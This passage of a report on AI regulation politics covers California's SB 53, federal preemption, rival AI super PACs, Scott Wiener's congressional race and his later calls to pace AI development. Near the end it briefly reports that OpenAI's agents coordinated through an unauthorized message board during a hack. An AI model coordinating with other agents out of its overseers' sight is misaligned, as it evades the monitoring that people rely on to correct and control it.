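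President Trump made the third attempt with an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discouraged states from regulating AI. According to The New Republic, a draft of the order called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and would have cut funding to states with laws like it. Wiener replied that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. SB 53 took effect as planned on 1 January 2026.

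In February Wiener told a conference in Washington that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) also reports him saying that SB 53 would make a good national standard. He said third-party audits might return under California's next governor, but Newsom revived the idea himself seven months later.

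### Familiar names on both sides

Many of the people fighting over preemption had also fought over SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had opposed the bill, wanted a single national policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored both California bills, said Meta was among the companies "lobbying most fervently" to block state regulation. In response to the argument that state laws would help China, he told The New Republic that Meta was working on endless feeds of AI-generated video, and that he doubted national security depended on developing them first.

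OpenAI's position is less clear. By the spring of 2026 it was lobbying large states to pass matching laws, while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the biggest donors to a political network that wanted to override state laws. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donations don't prove that the company was pursuing both policies, but they made its new support for state laws less convincing.

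People could oppose SB 1047 without supporting federal preemption. The House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto the bill in 2024 thought Congress should write the rules on catastrophic risk. A ban on state laws with no federal rules would not have achieved that.

Wiener has become slightly more opposed to federal preemption. In 2024 he said he would support a strong federal law even if it overrode his. Since then he has argued that Congress can normally preempt state laws only as part of comprehensive federal rules, and he expects a ban on state laws without such rules to be challenged in court. After his election in November 2026 he said he opposed broad preemption because states serve as laboratories for policy, a reason that would still apply if Congress passed a good law.

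### Two networks and their donors

In August 2025, while the Assembly was still working on SB 53, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that the network had $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation. Ron Conway, the Newsom donor who had opposed SB 1047, was among its early backers.

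The plan copied one from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who support unwelcome rules, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties. Such a fund can influence politicians even when it isn't spent, because a legislator considering an AI bill knows it exists.

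Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded Public First Action a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million, citing the danger that people would misuse AI models and that models might act outside their users' control.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
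|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, $20 million in February 2026; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million to the group's super PAC |
| Money raised | About $100 million at its launch | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to the group |
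| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The figures for Andreessen and Horowitz come from federal filings (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), as does the figure for Amodei's May donation (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*). Anthropic's $20 million is known because the company announced it. The side that campaigned for transparency from AI companies has less transparent finances than its opponents, because Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, although its super PACs do.

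Carson objected to the suggestion that his group was a tool of Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. Anthropic's $20 million gift in February was at most a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June, which supports him, but it is still a very large amount from one company that the group wants to see regulated.

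Sledge also reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition is probably less restrictive than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for the group's staff and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

Meta set up its own committee in California to support state candidates who favor lighter rules on technology. As a state committee, it reports to California officials, so federal totals for AI spending don't include it.

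### What the money bought

Fortune (2026) reported that by late June 2026, committees on Leading the Future's side had spent $22 million on elections and those on Public First's side nearly $28 million. In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 had blamed the veto on the industry's wealth. By 2026, the pro-regulation side could outspend its opponents, partly because one of the richest AI companies had joined it.

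The largest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the candidates included Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act. By February a super PAC allied with Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan's figures for the final spending add up to about $23 million, while Sledge's analysis of federal records gives $21.3 million for the two networks together.

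Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future, which had spent more than $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, could count the result as a success, although Lasher also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Public First had spent even more than Leading the Future, on the losing side.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

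Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. Republicans did badly in general that night, so their defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought about AI. The data center votes are better evidence, because people were voting on that subject alone. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, but someone can object to a data center because of electricity bills and have no opinion about catastrophic risk.

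Some of the industry's donors lost interest. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he did not plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

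### The race for Pelosi's seat

When Pelosi retired, Wiener's main opponent was Connie Chan, a Democratic member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, whom Pelosi endorsed in May 2026. Politico had speculated in 2024 that his main opponent would be Pelosi's daughter.

Wiener and Chan were the top two finishers in the June primary and advanced to the November election. Saikat Chakrabarti, who had spent a very large amount of his own money, finished a distant third and led no precincts in the early count, according to Barmann (2026) in *Chakrabarti Concedes Race for SF's Congressional Seat*.

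KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* reported that both finalists wanted to regulate AI but disagreed about how. Wiener presented himself as the legislator who had already taken on the technology companies. In his campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), he promised a federal AI regulator and national rules built on SB 53. His campaign slightly exaggerated his record by writing that SB 1047 had passed the legislature 32–1. That was an early Senate vote on a stricter version, and the final votes were much closer.

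On 13 October Mission Local reported that Public First Action was putting "another $3 million" behind Wiener. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, credited the news to Punchbowl News and noted that the sum might exceed everything Chan's campaign had. Federal law limits direct donations to a few thousand dollars, so outside groups have to spend larger sums themselves, without coordinating with the candidate. Some reports nevertheless described the money as a gift to Wiener or his campaign.

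At a debate that week, Chan questioned whether Wiener could be independent of an industry whose money was helping to elect him, and he answered that he had regulated AI, according to Zhou (2026), in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*. Wiener later told MIT Technology Review that the group backed him because he was the first American legislator to get an AI law passed. Over the summer, his campaign had used Anthropic's technology to build a chatbot that parodied Chan. The site's slogan was "Let's do nothing together", Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic* reported.

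The order of events mostly supports Wiener. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before Public First existed, and Anthropic at first declined to support it. The money came because of his views, so it can hardly have caused them. But Chan also asked about the future. SB 53 was closer than SB 1047 to what Anthropic had asked for, and a member of Congress who hopes for the same help in two years might listen to Anthropic more patiently than to its competitors.

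SB 53 was also open to attack. Chan and Wiener argued on stage about San Francisco Public Press's AI reporting, and the outlet's Michael Stoll thought the facts had been lost in the exchange (*Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates*, Stoll 2026). That reporting included *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025), which described how lawmakers had weakened the bill after industry lobbying. The criticism was fair, because Wiener campaigned on standing up to technology companies but had given up the audits and accepted much lower fines. His best defense was that Newsom had vetoed his earlier, stricter bill.

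Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the election. At that point Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5%, or by about 19,000 votes, with an estimated 57% of the ballots counted (Lopez (2026), in *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*).

### How much the result says about AI

Wiener's victory doesn't by itself show that the coalition behind SB 1047 had become stronger than the one that defeated it, because he had many other advantages. *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports at least $18 million in spending on his side and $5 million on Chan's. Even without Public First's spending, he would have had roughly three times as much money behind him as she did. He was also a state senator well known for his work on housing, and he had started campaigning earlier.

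Chakrabarti's result shows that money alone would not have been enough. The money also did not reliably help other candidates known for AI safety. Bores lost even though he had about five times as much from Public First as the $3 million reported for Wiener.

The election was also a poor test of whether voters wanted AI regulation, because both candidates supported it. The same was true in Manhattan, where Bores and Lasher both supported it. The leading candidates in these two heavily Democratic places competed over who would regulate AI better, and opposing regulation does not seem to have been an attractive position. That is probably better evidence about the coalitions than Wiener's margin, although it applies only to places like these.

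The race does show that writing a bill like SB 1047 need not end a legislator's career. Legislators might reasonably have feared in 2024 that it would, because the largest technology companies, wealthy investors and Pelosi all opposed the bill. Wiener wrote two such bills and then won Pelosi's seat, in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, by defeating the candidate she had endorsed.

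### From disclosure to a slowdown

Wiener's demands grew during the campaign. In 2025 he had described SB 53 as "very light touch". In his May 2026 platform, he said that "transparency is not enough" and called for minimum safety standards, independent checks that companies met them, and steep fines. Under his plan, federal officials could read whatever a company blacked out of its public documents, which California's officials cannot do under SB 53. Courts could halt a company's AI development, but only if it had violated the standards repeatedly and willfully.

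On 4 September he went further. In a letter with Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois state representative who wrote that state's law on third-party audits, he asked the leading AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. The companies would negotiate the agreement among themselves, and independent third parties would verify that they kept to it. The lawmakers called it a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. State senators Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois also signed the letter.

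They were reacting to new reports on the Hugging Face hack, including the discovery that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. OpenAI had also just unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company rates as critical. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office, stresses that the pact would not replace government action. The pact was meant to get the companies to act while governments caught up.

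The request was surprising because Wiener had argued in 2024 that nobody should rely on AI companies' voluntary promises. Independent verification would make this promise stronger than the earlier ones, because a company could not quietly break it. But any company could still refuse to sign, and those that signed would then lose ground to it. Competitors that agree to slow down together might also violate antitrust law. A statute would avoid both problems, but no legislature was going to pass one that month.

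Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) summarizes a post-election interview in which Wiener told MIT Technology Review what he wanted from Congress: a powerful federal regulator, testing and audits, whistleblower protection and a kill switch. SB 1047 had also included audits and a kill switch. For the regulator, he pointed to a proposal by Ro Khanna, who had signed the letter against that bill. He also hoped to join a select committee on AI if Democrats created one.

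By 3 December Wiener was asking for much more, telling an Axios event in San Francisco that Congress should take "very strong action" within its first 100 days. Lotz (2026) reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* that Wiener wanted to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, until strong safeguards existed, and perhaps permanently. He also wanted to limit the computing power that companies devote to research, development and training, so that more would go to consumer products and safety research.

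SB 1047 contained nothing like this. It let companies train models of any size as long as they took precautions, and its supporters insisted for much of 2024 that it would not slow anyone down. Opponents who suspected that the bill was a first step toward limits on AI development can now cite Wiener's own proposals. He would answer that the technology has changed. Many people had just interpreted a report by METR as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, and Wiener called the report "very concerning".

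His reaction is also relevant to Chan's question about his independence, since the limits he proposed would apply to Anthropic, which had given millions to his supporters. The evidence is inconclusive, because Anthropic's chief executive had also called for slower development. Wiener's vote on a rule that Anthropic opposes would be a better test.

Wiener will have less power over AI policy in Washington than he had in Sacramento, at least at first. He will be a freshman, although he joins a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*). Members of Congress had become more willing to do so by September, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that the process might not be quick. Wiener called himself only "cautiously optimistic". Any bill will need either a two-thirds vote in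 both houses or the signature of President Trump, who has called concerns about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax".
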